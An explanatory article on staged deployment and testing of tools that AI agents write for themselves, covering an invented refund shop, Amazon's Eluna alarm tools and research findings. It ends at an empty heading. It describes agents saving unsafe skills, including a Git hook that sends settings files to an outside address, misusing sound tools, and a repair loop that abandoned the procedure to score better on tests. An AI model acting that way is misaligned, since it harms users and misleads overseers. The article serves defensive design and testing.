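# Staged deployment of tools that AI agents write for themselves

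## What agent-created tools are and why they are phased in

Some AI agents write their own tools. An agent that has worked out how to do a task saves the procedure as a function, a script or a set of written instructions, and calls it again when a similar task comes up. Such a tool can spend money or delete files, and often no person has read it, so staged deployment increases its autonomy gradually. At first the tool only reports what it would do. Later it acts when a person approves, then alone on small matters, and finally alone across its whole job.

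An agent is a language model run in a loop with software. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. A tool is a function, script or stored procedure that the agent can call, and a call is one use of a tool with particular inputs. Many writers call a stored tool a "skill". *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "tool" only for a single fixed operation, such as a web search, and "skill" for a saved procedure of several steps. For deployment, the broad sense of "tool", which covers both, is more useful because either can do damage when it runs.

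Suppose a web shop receives 200 refund requests a day for late parcels, 60 of them for 20 euros or less. Support staff decide each request with help from an agent, which looks up the order, reads the carrier's tracking record, compares the delivery date with the promised one and calculates the refund. After many such requests, the agent writes a function that takes an order number, goes through the same steps and pays the refund. This function is a candidate tool, which means that the agent has written it but nobody has yet approved it for any live use.

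### From solved task to saved tool

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and its cycle of solving, saving and retrieving is still the basic one for agent-created tools. GPT-4, the language model behind the agent, writes a program for a task such as crafting a stone shovel. The game runs the program and returns any error messages to the model, which tries again. A separate instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task is done. If it is, the agent saves the program in a library, indexed by an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the meaning) of its description. If four rounds fail, the agent moves on to another task. Later the agent searches the library by meaning, retrieves the five closest programs, and may build a new program out of them. The agent made diamond tools in one of three trials with the library and in none of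 three without it. The library also helped AutoGPT, an agent by other developers, finish some tasks that it had failed every time without the library.

In the same month, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, split the work between a strong model and a cheaper one. GPT-4 wrote a Python function from three worked examples, turned three more into tests, and packaged the function with samples of how to call it. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the package to answer new questions, and the pair did about as well as GPT-4 alone at much lower cost. A third model, the dispatcher, matched each incoming request to an existing tool or set it aside until there were enough similar requests to justify a new one. When a test failed, GPT-4 corrected the way the test called the function, not the function itself, and gave up on the tool only if the failures passed a set limit.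 Such thin testing was reasonable for puzzles like sorting words, where a wrong answer does no harm.

Among other early systems, *CREATOR* added a reflection phase after execution, and *CRAFT* condensed GPT-4's solutions into reusable snippets, according to the survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025). The practice of having a strong model write tools for a cheaper one to use has also lasted. In *Agentic4PDM* (2026), a system that diagnoses faults in industrial machines, GPT-5.6 wrote the measuring tools in advance. The smaller model that runs the diagnosis picks from a fixed list of these tools and never writes code.

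There was little research on libraries that change over time until 2025, and it has grown very fast since. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) collected 124 papers up to the end of May 2026, of which 2 are from 2023, none from 2024, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

Products followed within the same short period. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic introduced a format for skills, which are folders containing an instruction file and, if needed, scripts. In *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, Anthropic said it hoped that agents would one day create and evaluate skills on their own. A month later Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* described agents that save working code as functions for later use, and warned that such code needs a sandbox (a sealed-off place to run), resource limits and monitoring. By April 2026 Google employees Nigam and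 Saboo (2026) were explaining in *Developer's Guide to Building ADK Agents with Skills* how to build a "skill factory", an agent that writes new skills and loads them while it runs. They still recommended that a person review the result.

The clearest reversal came from OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. Under the version of its *Skill Workshop* announced in June 2026, every skill the agent drafted would wait as a proposal until the user accepted it. According to the current *Skill Workshop* documentation, changes now apply immediately by default, and the software keeps the previous version so that the user can undo them. Users can still choose to review what the agent learns in the background before it takes effect. Hermes Agent, a similar product, also writes skills freely unless the user turns on an approval gate, according to Nous Research's *Skills System*. Undoing a change is a reasonable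 remedy for a badly worded checklist, but it restores the skill's old text and does not recover money the skill has already paid out.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) described agents that improve themselves with no human involvement as an aspiration rather than the norm. But at least these two products now do something narrower without human involvement by default: they save procedures and reuse them.

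### How such a tool differs from one that staff wrote

When a programmer at the shop writes a refund function, a colleague usually reads it before it goes live, and both of them know what it is for. When the agent writes one, it goes live without that review or that shared understanding of its purpose. OpenClaw and Hermes automatically scan new skills for dangerous patterns, but such scans can't judge whether a parcel that arrived on the promised day, but an hour late, deserves a refund.

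Tools are harder to review when agents write a lot of them. Under OpenClaw's default settings, a background process reviews a conversation after ten rounds of model activity and saves whatever seems worth keeping, and the software archives skills that nobody has used for 30 days. If the user chooses to review drafts first, the process stops saving new ones once an agent has 50 waiting. A company with many agents would have a separate queue for each.

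Agents can also reuse a saved tool in situations its author did not foresee. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent for a Git hook (a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves work to a shared project) that also sends local settings files to an outside address. The user wants it kept as the standard, so the agent saves the routine as a skill. Much later, in a new session, somebody asks only for the standard hooks on a fresh copy of a project, and the agent follows the saved skill and sends the files out. Without the skill, the same request is harmless. Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried the harm into later tasks that contained nothing malicious. The researchers deliberately made nine of the 21 tasks in each episode malicious, and they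 ran every agent on the same underlying model. The experiment therefore shows that saved skills can spread harm to later tasks, but it does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary work.

Last, an error in a tool repeats every time the agent calls it. OpenClaw's June announcement said that a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill becomes part of how the agent works from then on. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about security holes, which spread to every later use of the tool. In the invented shop, suppose the agent wrote its refund function from domestic orders, and a foreign carrier reports dates with the month first. The function reads 3 April as 4 March. A clerk would be confused by the first such parcel and ask, but the function swaps the day and month in every ambiguous date from that carrier until somebody notices.

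Despite their drawbacks, stored tools are faster than having the agent write fresh code for each request, and their results vary less from one run to the next. Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*, replaced fresh code with stored tools in an Amazon warehouse system and got faster answers with fewer errors. Storing the code also lets an inspector audit the exact version that ran.

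The gain depends on the work staying the same. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes OpsHarness, a system that finds the causes of computer failures. OpsHarness stores descriptions of methods and has the agent write the code anew each time, because data layouts differ between systems and a stored script tends to break on a layout it was not written for. Procedures that agents write for themselves also do not reliably improve their performance. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark from February 2026 in which skills curated by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the exact figures may be out of date.

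Staged deployment depends on stored code staying exactly the same between calls, so that a tool's past results are some evidence of how it will handle the next one. When an agent writes new code for each request, a run of good results is some evidence about the model, but the code about to run has no record of its own. Skills that consist of written instructions fall in between, since the text stays the same but the model interprets it afresh at each use.

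### Admitting a tool and allowing a call

Deployment involves deciding whether to admit a tool to the library and whether to allow each call. People often treat these as one decision. The shop could be right to admit the refund function and still wrong to let it send 400 euros to a customer account opened the day before. A clerk who approves one refund has checked only that payment and learnt very little about how the code handles other cases.

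Research on failures supports keeping the creation of a tool separate from its use. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports an overall unsafe rate of 65.5% when agents make and reuse their own tools. It counts a case as unsafe if the tool has a vulnerability, or if the tool is sound but the agent uses it without a check that the situation called for. A review at admission can catch a faulty tool but is unlikely to catch careless use, which happens later. Mao and colleagues divide the process further, into writing a skill, retrieving it and acting on it, and found that the same skill-writing method failed at different stages on different agents.

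Products differ in how well they handle the separation. Hermes has one setting for approving the skills an agent writes and another for approving dangerous commands, so an owner can use either without the other. In OpenClaw, an agent can always see the skills it has written, even if the owner has set a list of permitted skills, and hiding a skill requires archiving it. Admitting a skill in OpenClaw therefore also makes it available to the agent that wrote it, and any limit on what the skill can do has to come from elsewhere.

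### The four stages

A candidate tool that has passed its tests can enter live use through four stages. The table sets out what changes at each.

| Stage | Who decides | What can take effect | Evidence the stage yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The staff or system already doing the work | Nothing; the tool reports what it would do | How often the tool's proposal matches the real decision |
| Approved use | A person, before each call | The calls that the person approves | The correction rate (the share of outputs a reviewer changed or rejected), and whether approved actions go through properly |
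| Probation | The agent for low-risk calls; a person for the rest | Low-risk calls at once, under extra monitoring; others after approval | Failures and complaints when nobody checks beforehand |
| Automatic use | The agent | Any call within the tool's approved scope | The long-run failure rate, and signs that changed conditions have made the tool wrong |

Each stage can reveal problems that the previous one could not, but a bad tool also does more harm there. In a dry run, the shop's function sends no payments, so the test can't show whether it pays twice when the payment system is slow to respond. Approved use would reveal this with a clerk watching. But as long as the clerk stops the bad refunds, the shop can't see what happens without a clerk. On probation, the function pays the 60 small refunds by itself, and a clerk still approves the other 140. A wrongly granted small refund costs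 at most 20 euros. Promotion means moving a tool to a stage with less human checking, and demotion means moving it back to one with more.

The sequence combines several practices rather than following one published standard. Kujanpää and colleagues run a new version of their agent alongside the live one before switching to it. Hermes asks for approval of dangerous commands. Software companies have long released changes to a small share of users first. An operator may have good reason to merge stages or skip one. For example, approving every call to a tool that only looks up tracking records would have very little benefit.

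### Levels of autonomy

The best-known related scheme applies to whole agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At the second, the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work. At the third, the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for preferences and direction. At the fourth, the user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential. At the highest, the user is an observer, who can read a log and switch the agent off in an emergency.

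They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so even a very able agent can be required to ask before it acts. Staged deployment relies on the same idea, since it holds back a tool that may well be correct. Approved use roughly matches the approver's level, and automatic use comes close to the observer's, though a shop that can demote a tool for some calls and not others has more control than an off-switch gives. The stages apply to a single tool, and during probation to a single class of calls, so the same agent may pay a 15-euro refund on its own but have to ask before paying a 150-euro one.

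Feng and colleagues call their account descriptive, and they give no rule for moving an agent up a level. The closest they come to one is a test that starts with no user involvement and adds more until the agent reaches a set score. That order is harmless on benchmark tasks, but with real refunds the agent would start by making payments unsupervised.

They also propose certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. A new tool can void the certificate, and the developer must then renew it, perhaps by a quicker route if the change is minor. This seems workable for an agent whose tools come from its developers. But an agent that saves new procedures as it works could void its certificate several times a week, which is a good argument for attaching permission to the tool rather than to the agent.

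## A system in use: Amazon's warehouse alarm tools

Kujanpää and colleagues (July 2026) give the fullest account so far of agent-made tools in everyday use, following the Amazon warehouse system from the writing of the tools to the faults that appeared after they went live. Other companies have described comparable systems in less detail. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a larger system at Microsoft that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month, but it reports results for the whole platform, not for each stored procedure. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that investigates computer failures. The agent's skills and tools change only after a replay of past incidents and approval by the team that owns them, but engineers, not the agent, write many of them.

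### The alarms and the written procedure

In an Amazon warehouse that prepares orders for dispatch, a fault at one station can back up the main conveyor and slow work throughout the building within minutes. Operators used to diagnose such faults by reading dashboards and following a written procedure. Now an alarm starts an agent called Eluna, which works through the procedure, looks for the cause and decides how to respond.

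*Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as a graph with 63 nodes, of which 44 are decisions the agent has to make and 19 are actions. For example, the agent may take workers off a station only if it decides that the belt that collects the parcels is empty enough. It must average the readings for each quarter of the belt over the five minutes before the latest reading, leave out any more than ten minutes old, and compare the two halves of the belt with their limits.

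Before the team introduced stored tools, Eluna handed each such decision to a sub-agent, a separate session of the model that is given only the instructions for that node. The sub-agent wrote code to fetch the readings and do the arithmetic. At the next alarm, another sub-agent wrote the code again, and small differences between the versions sometimes led to different verdicts. Now each of the 44 decisions has a tool that fetches the live readings, looks up the site's limit, and returns a verdict with the value it found, the limit and a short explanation.

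### Writing and repairing a tool

Before a model writes a tool, a sub-agent investigates a few sample cases using real queries, and the software keeps a trace of its work. The trace contains the code the sub-agent ran, the columns and values that came back, and whether its verdict was right. GLM-4.7, a large model that anyone can download, reads the trace and the text of the procedure and writes a candidate tool. The software then runs the candidate on labelled cases, which are past situations with a known correct verdict. If the candidate gets some wrong, the model writes a brief diagnosis and a corrected version, for up to three rounds.

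The trace helps with mistakes that the text of the procedure does little to prevent. One tool was supposed to return "true" when there were no violations, but models kept adding a condition that the count must be above zero. When the sub-agent made the same mistake on a sample case, the trace showed that the verdict was wrong, and the model left the condition out of later versions. Models writing from the text alone also often rounded a number before comparing it with the limit, and the working code in the trace helped with this error.

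To measure what each part of the method contributed, Kujanpää and colleagues left parts out and regenerated the whole set of tools, 30 times for most versions and 10 times for the version with only the procedure text. They counted a tool as correct only if it passed every held-out test case, meaning those not used to write or repair it. The table shows the share of tools that were correct.

| Method | Tools written by GLM-4.7 | By GLM-5 | By Qwen3 235B | By GLM-4.7 Flash |
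|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure text only | 75.7% | 76.8% | 74.2% | 56.4% |
| Text and trace | 84.9% | 83.4% | 71.6% | 60.4% |
| Text and repair | 89.3% | 88.0% | 79.9% | 58.7% |
| Text, trace and repair | 94.5% | 93.6% | 81.1% | 65.8% |

About a quarter of the tools GLM-4.7 wrote from the text alone failed at least one held-out case. Using both the trace and repair cut that to about one in eighteen. More repair did not make up for a missing trace. When the team let GLM-4.7 try three different repairs in each round, it used 55% more tokens (the units of text that models process) than the best version with repair alone, and the share of correct tools fell from 89.3% to 87.0%.

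How well the method works depends a good deal on the model. Qwen3 235B incorrectly inferred column names and data types from the trace, and some of its tools then crashed on cases it had handled correctly without the trace. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 reached 94.3% with ten rounds of repair and no trace. Adding the trace cut its token use by 29% but hardly improved its accuracy. An operator who changes the model that writes the tools therefore can't assume that the old pass rate still holds.

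### Where the last errors came from

Of the 44 tools the team deployed, 42 passed every held-out case. Most of the remaining failures across the repeated runs had little to do with programming skill. Adding training cases raised the pass rate by about 2 percentage points, and rewriting an ambiguous instruction in the procedure raised it by another 3.3, to 99.9%. Similarly, Liu and colleagues report that when warehouse experts reviewed the work of the agent as a whole, the remaining errors came from gaps in the procedure and from bad data.

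The tool that checks the collector belt went wrong in a more worrying way. In one run, the model's first version was nearly right, but it left out readings taken exactly at the start of the five-minute window and so failed six test cases. After two rounds of repair, the model had dropped the five-minute window and was averaging over the full ten minutes. This version failed fewer cases, but it no longer followed the procedure. Anyone who looked only at the test score would have preferred the worse tool, which is a strong reason for a person to read the code as well.

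The correct verdicts used to score the tools came from a program. Experts explained the logic of each node, and the researchers turned it into a program, checked it with the experts, and used it to label the past cases. A tool passes if it agrees with this program, so if the experts and researchers shared a misunderstanding, a tool would score higher by repeating it.

The researchers give two reasons for having a model write the tools even though people had already written correct code for every node. They say that code, their labelling program, could not have been used live because it reads complete records of the past, while a live tool has to handle missing rows and differently arranged data. They also expect the main saving to come later, from maintenance, because the pipeline can rewrite a tool whenever a data source changes.

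The method also works with far fewer labels than the team used. The pass rate was 91.8% with five labelled cases per node, and 91.6% with none if the model wrote ten candidates for each tool and the software chose a provisional answer by majority vote. With no labels and only one candidate, the pass rate was 8.6 points lower. But the researchers needed labelled cases to measure these pass rates. A company with no labels could build tools in the same way but would have no comparable estimate of how many were wrong.

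### Errors and speed

To test whether the tools helped the agent, the researchers ran 1,500 past alarms three times with the tools and three times without, on each of two smaller models that they had trained for the job. The share of alarms that the agent got wrong fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with Qwen3 32B and from 1.7% to 0.8% with GLM-4.5-Air. The gain is only about one percentage point because the agent was already good, but it is unlikely to be luck. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 0.3 to 1.7 points for Qwen3 32B and 0.5 to 1.4 points for GLM-4.5-Air. The researchers attribute the improvement to the consistency of stored code.

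Speed improved far more. In production, the tools cut the median time per alarm by 42%, largely because the sub-agents had less code to write. The tools' short, structured answers also made the sub-agents unnecessary. In a controlled test, the main agent called the tools directly, and the median time fell by a further 62%, with an error rate of about 0.7%. Amazon keeps the actual times secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders can't tell how long each alarm now takes.

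### Going live

All of these accuracy figures come from past alarms, where a mistake had no consequences. Before switching to a new version of the agent, the team does a shadow run, in which the new version handles live alarms alongside the current one but its decisions don't take effect. People review the cases where the two disagree. This focuses reviewers' limited time on the alarms most likely to contain a mistake. It is less useful for catching mistakes that both versions make, because then there is no disagreement to review.

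After the switch, the agent calls the tools without asking anyone. Every call leaves a record of the tool's version, inputs and output. A monitoring agent checks these records in batches for patterns that a single alarm can't show, such as a tool that starts answering "true" much more often. When it flags a tool, the team runs the writing and repair process again. The new version goes live only after it passes the held-out cases and a person reviews it. Since the agent that calls the tools doesn't depend on a particular tool version, the team can install a new version or return to an old one by changing a setting.

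Live use exposed three faults, all of them in the data that the tools read:

- One field had a different data type in the live system from the one in the test system. Code written afresh for each alarm had quietly adapted to the difference. The stored tool failed in the same way every time, and this led the team to the cause.
- One data source counted all events so far, although the procedure was about events still active. The tool passed its tests. In live use it gave so many positive verdicts that the monitoring agent flagged it.
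- One source switched without notice from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. The monitoring agent noticed that the values had shifted.

The first fault is an argument for stored tools, since fresh code had been hiding a real inconsistency. The other two are more troubling because the tool ran normally and returned a well-formed answer. Tests could not have caught the third, because the source changed later. The monitoring agent caught both, but the third was easier to detect because a sudden hundredfold drop stands out against a tool's own history. In the second, events were miscounted from the tool's first day, so there was no healthy period to compare them with. The agent caught that fault because the share of positive verdicts was high enough to look odd. A data error that changed one verdict in fifty might well have gone unnoticed, and the three known faults don't show how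 many such errors there are.

### When a tool fails

A fallback is whatever does the work when a tool fails or is withdrawn. At Amazon, the fallback is the agent's old method, which was to write code for every node. If a tool stops with an error, the agent writes code for that node and continues working on the alarm.

This fallback can weaken if an agent trains only with working tools, because it gets no practice working without them, and the weakness would appear when a tool broke. The team therefore trained its two smaller models on examples that GLM-4.7 produced by handling past alarms. In 4,500 of these runs GLM-4.7 had the tools, though the team withheld some of them, and in 1,500 it had none. The team kept only the runs in which every observation, cause and action was correct, about 92% of the total. Roughly a quarter of the remaining examples show the whole job done without tools.

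This fallback starts only when an error is visible. It would have handled the field with the wrong data type, but not the miscounted events or the switch to decimals, because in those cases the tool appeared to have succeeded. In principle, the agent could notice such a problem itself, because the tool returns the value and the limit along with the verdict, and a reading of 0.75 against a limit of, say, 60 ought to look strange.

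Agents are not very good at noticing such things. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through multi-step tasks and corrupted one tool result in each. When the tool returned an error message, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in only 58.8%. Part of that was background noise, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no tampering. Instructing them to check every result made no difference. The models were general-purpose, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and not the newest, and most of the altered numbers were off by only 20 to 60 percent, much less than in Amazon's case. Even so, the results suggest that an operator should not count on the agent to catch bad verdicts and needs monitoring across many calls to find them.

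### Read-only tools and the actions that follow

Each of the 44 tools only reads data and returns a verdict, so a broken tool can't by itself stop a conveyor or move a worker. This is probably why the team could go from a shadow run to live use without having a person approve each call.

But the agent acts on the verdicts. When Amazon announced Project Eluna in October 2025, it described a system that recommended actions to operators, with a first pilot in Tennessee. By July 2026, Liu and colleagues had reported that the agent had handled about 8,000 triggers at one warehouse, which led to 3,435 process alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets. These figures cover all of the agent's work, not only its work with stored tools. If the belt tool wrongly reports that the belt is empty enough, the next step may move workers away from a station that is about to clog. The opposite error leaves workers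 where they aren't needed.

The risk of a read-only tool therefore depends on what happens to its result. Suppose the invented shop split its refund function into two tools, one to decide whether a parcel was late and another to pay. The first would never touch the shop's money, but if the second paid whenever the first returned "late", a misread date would cost as much as before. An operator who lets a tool skip a stage because it only reads data should first check what the agent does with the result.

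The Amazon system is also less autonomous than the phrase "agent-made tools" may suggest. The written procedure determines which tools exist, so the agent can't decide to add one to the existing 44. People decide whether a new version goes live. The researchers say they cannot yet guarantee that the automatic checks would catch every failure without human review, and they leave full automation as an open problem. An assistant that saves whatever procedure seems useful and starts using it at once has neither of these limits, so Amazon's good results are not evidence that it would work well.

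The team reports more than 5,000 live alarms without a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version of a tool. This is encouraging but limited evidence. Each alarm follows only some of the paths through the procedure, so a tool on a rare branch may have run only a few times. There may also have been many mistakes without rollbacks, because the team usually fixes a faulty tool by writing a better version rather than restoring the old one. The team has also never had to reverse a change in an emergency. At Microsoft, by contrast, Malik reports that automatic demotion has worked at least once. A firmware update changed the format of some output, which broke a stored procedure, and the system moved the procedure back to a mode in which a model interprets the output.

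All of this comes from the people who built the system and covers only one application. They think the application was suitable because it had a written procedure that the agent must follow, a stable source of data, and a need for speed or for records that an auditor can check. The approach hasn't been tested with looser instructions. Refunds for late parcels would share most of these features, so the methods for writing and testing the tools and monitoring their verdicts should carry over fairly well. Payment is different because a refund tool that runs twice could pay the customer twice, while a tool that only reads data can be rerun safely.

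## Checking a candidate tool before it touches live systems

Amazon could test its tools against a written procedure and a store of labelled cases. An agent that writes a tool on its own initiative usually has neither, so the operator has to supply them. A thorough check has six steps. The operator writes down what the tool should do, scans its code, and runs it in an isolated environment. The operator then tests it on past cases that the agent never saw while writing it, on cases that the system already gets right, and on cases in which the tool should not run at all. The steps that take the least effort come first, so that code rejected by the scan is never run.

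### Whether untested tools help

Self-written skills lowered agents' pass rates more in the June 2026 version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) than in the earlier version that Jiang and colleagues cited. The newer version used 87 tasks in fields from finance to software engineering, each with an automatic pass-or-fail check. One session of an agent read a task and wrote a skill for it without solving it, and a fresh session then tried to solve the task with that skill. Compared with having no skill, pass rates fell by 8.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, by 11.3 for Codex with GPT-5.5 and by 11.5 for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skills curated by people raised the same agents' pass rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points. The losses in the two versions are not directly comparable, because the benchmark's tasks changed between them, according to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026).

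Bad content explains only part of the drop. In 10 of the 12 runs the researchers examined on Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skill in the second session, so its content can't have affected the result. On one Claude Code task, the agent spent the whole run writing the skill and never delivered an answer.

Nobody had tested these skills before use, either. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which covers investment tasks, also found that skills an agent writes and uses in one sitting usually don't help. It leaves open whether they would help if somebody kept, tested and corrected them over time. CoEvoSkills, one of the systems in Li's survey of evolving skill libraries, provides better evidence for testing. When its developers removed the component that verifies new skills, the pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 71.1% to 41.1%.

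### Flawed tools and unsafe use

A tool can do its job well and still be dangerous. *Your Agent May Misevolve* tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write and save a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second task was similar but could contain a trap, such as an archive holding a file whose path leads out of the folder and into the system's list of user accounts. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely.

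The average unsafe rate was 65.5%. In 34.5% of cases the tool itself was flawed, and in 31.0% the agent misused a sound one. The paper's introduction gives a figure of "over 76%", but in its results only GPT-4o reaches 76%, and the other seven models range from 56% to 68%. The researchers built every case around a known type of security flaw, so these rates do not estimate the risk in ordinary work. The judge was also one of the eight models tested, and it had the lowest unsafe rate.

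The researchers wrote five further cases by hand, one of which involves no attacker. In that case, an agent writes a tool that removes personal data from customer records, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. It later uses the same tool on medical records. The tool removes the listed items but leaves in the patients' ages and postal codes, which together can be enough to identify somebody. No test on customer records would have exposed the problem, because the list may have been adequate for those records.

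Newer models did somewhat better on the same kind of test. In a February follow-up, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran 25 two-task cases on 11 models. The share of cases in which an agent reused its tool with an unsafe result ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the researchers added a reminder to treat self-made tools as potentially unsafe, Gemini 3 Pro went from 14 unsafe cases to 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 10, and Kimi K2 rose from 10 to 13. With so few cases, Kimi K2's rise may be due to chance, but an operator can't assume that a reminder will work on a given model.

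The original paper proposes scanning each new tool for flaws before it enters the library, and having a second model recheck the tool to catch unsafe use whenever the agent reuses it in a new context. Both remedies are sensible, but the researchers did not test either.

### The contract

Testing a tool requires a statement of what it is for. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by six parts: the condition that activates it, its instructions, the preconditions for using it, the tools it may call, the steps it follows and the effects it should have. Under its permission rule, a skill may run only if every tool it uses is allowed in the current context (T(s) ⊆ T(permitted)), so the same skill may be allowed in one session and forbidden in another.

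A contract for a tool that changes something in the world also needs to specify whether repeating a call is harmless, because agents, like much ordinary software, retry when a reply is slow. The contract for the invented shop might look like this.

| Part | Entry for the refund function |
|---|---|
| Inputs | One order number |
| Outputs | The amount paid, or the reason for paying nothing |
| Preconditions | The parcel arrived after the promised date, and the shop has not already refunded the delay |
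| Effects | One payment to the customer, one note on the order and one email |
| Permissions | Read orders and tracking records, and create refunds |
| Repeated calls | Harmless only if the payment system rejects a second refund for the same delay |

Writing the contract brings out disagreements about the job. Under the wording "after the promised date", a parcel that comes on the right day but an hour late doesn't qualify for a refund, and the shop's managers may find that they had never decided this. In the medical records case, a contract limiting the tool to customer records would have given the agent or the surrounding software something to check the new request against.

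The agent can draft the contract, but a person who knows the job should correct and approve it. If the agent derives the contract from its own code, the contract will describe what the code does, including its mistakes, and every later test will only check that the code does what it already does. The contract also doesn't enforce anything by itself. The permissions in particular have to be set on the account the tool runs under, so that a tool without permission to change customer addresses can't change them, even if its code includes instructions to do so.

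### Scanning the code and running it in isolation

A static scan examines code without running it. It can look for passwords written into the program, unchecked file paths, commands that delete data, and connections to services not listed in the contract. It is quick enough to repeat after every edit. But it will pass a function that swaps the day and month in a date, because the code is valid.

An operator can also ask a language model to review the code, but the quality of this check varies widely. In another experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, agents received 371 samples of popular software projects into which the researchers had inserted malicious code. The best of six models refused to turn the code into a tool in only 7.28% of cases. When explicitly told to assess safety before deciding, that model refused in 69.0%. In the February follow-up, a safety reminder cut the share of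 malicious projects that Gemini 3 Pro accepted from 95% to under 3%, but Doubao Seed 1.8 still accepted 83% with the reminder. These were downloaded projects rather than code the agents had written, but an operator who plans to use a model as a reviewer should first give it some deliberately bad tools and count how many it finds.

Next the tool runs in a sandbox with copies of the data and imitations of the services it calls. Li and colleagues provide a useful pattern. Their system starts each trial in a fresh container (a sealed software environment) and deletes it afterwards so that nothing carries over to the next. Each task also specifies whether it needs no network access, open access or access only to named addresses.

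The shop would replace its payment system with an imitation that records each request and moves no money. A tester could then call the function twice with the same order number, or have the imitation accept a payment but delay its reply until the function times out and retries. The function fails the test if the record shows two payments. The tester should also compare every change in the sandbox with the effects listed in the contract. An extra email or an altered customer record is a fault even if the refund was correct.

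Such tests are good at finding crashes, double payments and undeclared effects, but they are only as realistic as the imitation. Amazon's field, which had one data type in the test system and another in the live system, passed every such test. A real payment provider may also have limits and delays that nobody thought to copy.

### Held-out cases

The sandbox tests show whether the tool runs properly, but the shop also needs held-out cases to check whether it gives the right answer. It can use past refund requests that clerks have already decided. It should set some aside before the agent starts writing and store them where the agent can't read them. Once the agent has used a failed case to repair the function, that case no longer counts as held out, and the shop needs a new one.

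A random sample of past requests would mostly contain ordinary domestic orders, so a function that misreads one foreign carrier's dates could still score well. The shop should also add unusual cases, such as foreign carriers, split deliveries, orders with a changed address, and parcels that arrived just before midnight. It should report these results separately, because combining them with the random sample would make the overall error rate misleading.

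Testing a tool on held-out cases shows whether it works only on the examples it was built from. The test doesn't cover situations that have never arisen and, as with Amazon's labels, a function scores higher if it repeats the mistakes people made in the recorded answers. A second person should recheck at least the cases where the function and the clerk disagree, because sometimes the function will be right.

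### Regression tests

A regression test reruns cases that already pass to check whether a change has broken any of them. It matters for every edit, even one meant only to tidy up a skill. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find problems in expert-written skills and improve them, without running anything or getting any feedback. On SkillsBench, the pass rate of agents using the rewritten skills was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite and 14.6 points lower after thirty. All six models did worse, even though each used its own rewrites.

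To find out what the rewrites lost, the researchers also had each model write ten skills from a one-sentence description of the topic, without seeing the expert's version, and checked which of the expert's items appeared in them. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten had survived, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. The models were therefore much more likely to drop what the expert knew and they would not have written themselves. Restoring these lost items recovered most of the drop on SkillsBench. In the shop's case, a rewrite might remove a line saying that one carrier puts the month first.

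This study covered written instructions but not the accompanying scripts, so its numbers may not apply to code. The precaution still applies, so each time the shop corrects a fault, it should add the case that revealed the fault to the regression tests. That way, a later edit can't bring the fault back unnoticed.

Regression tests need to cover the whole agent as well as the new function, because a new tool can interfere with old ones. Even if the new tool works correctly, the agent may choose it for requests that an older tool handled better. Li describes a study in which performance fell sharply once a single agent had more than roughly 64 to 128 skills to choose from. But regression tests protect only the behaviour that somebody thought to include, and a new tool has no past failures to base tests on.

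### Cases in which the tool should not run

Most tests check whether a tool works when called. The operator also needs cases in which the agent should not call it. For the refund function, these would include a customer who only wants to know where a parcel is, a damaged item that arrived on time, and a late parcel that the shop has already refunded. If the agent calls it anyway, the function should check its preconditions and refuse to pay. It is worth testing the agent's decision and the function's checks separately, because good checks can hide the fact that the agent keeps calling the function when it shouldn't.

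These cases catch descriptions that are too broad, such as "handles delivery complaints". Descriptions can also be too narrow, as the unopened skills on SkillsBench show, so the set should include ordinary late parcels where the agent ought to choose the function. The set can't include misuse that nobody has imagined. Whoever tested the personal-data tool might well not have thought of medical records, so each call still needs its own check.

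### The FinSkillOps gate

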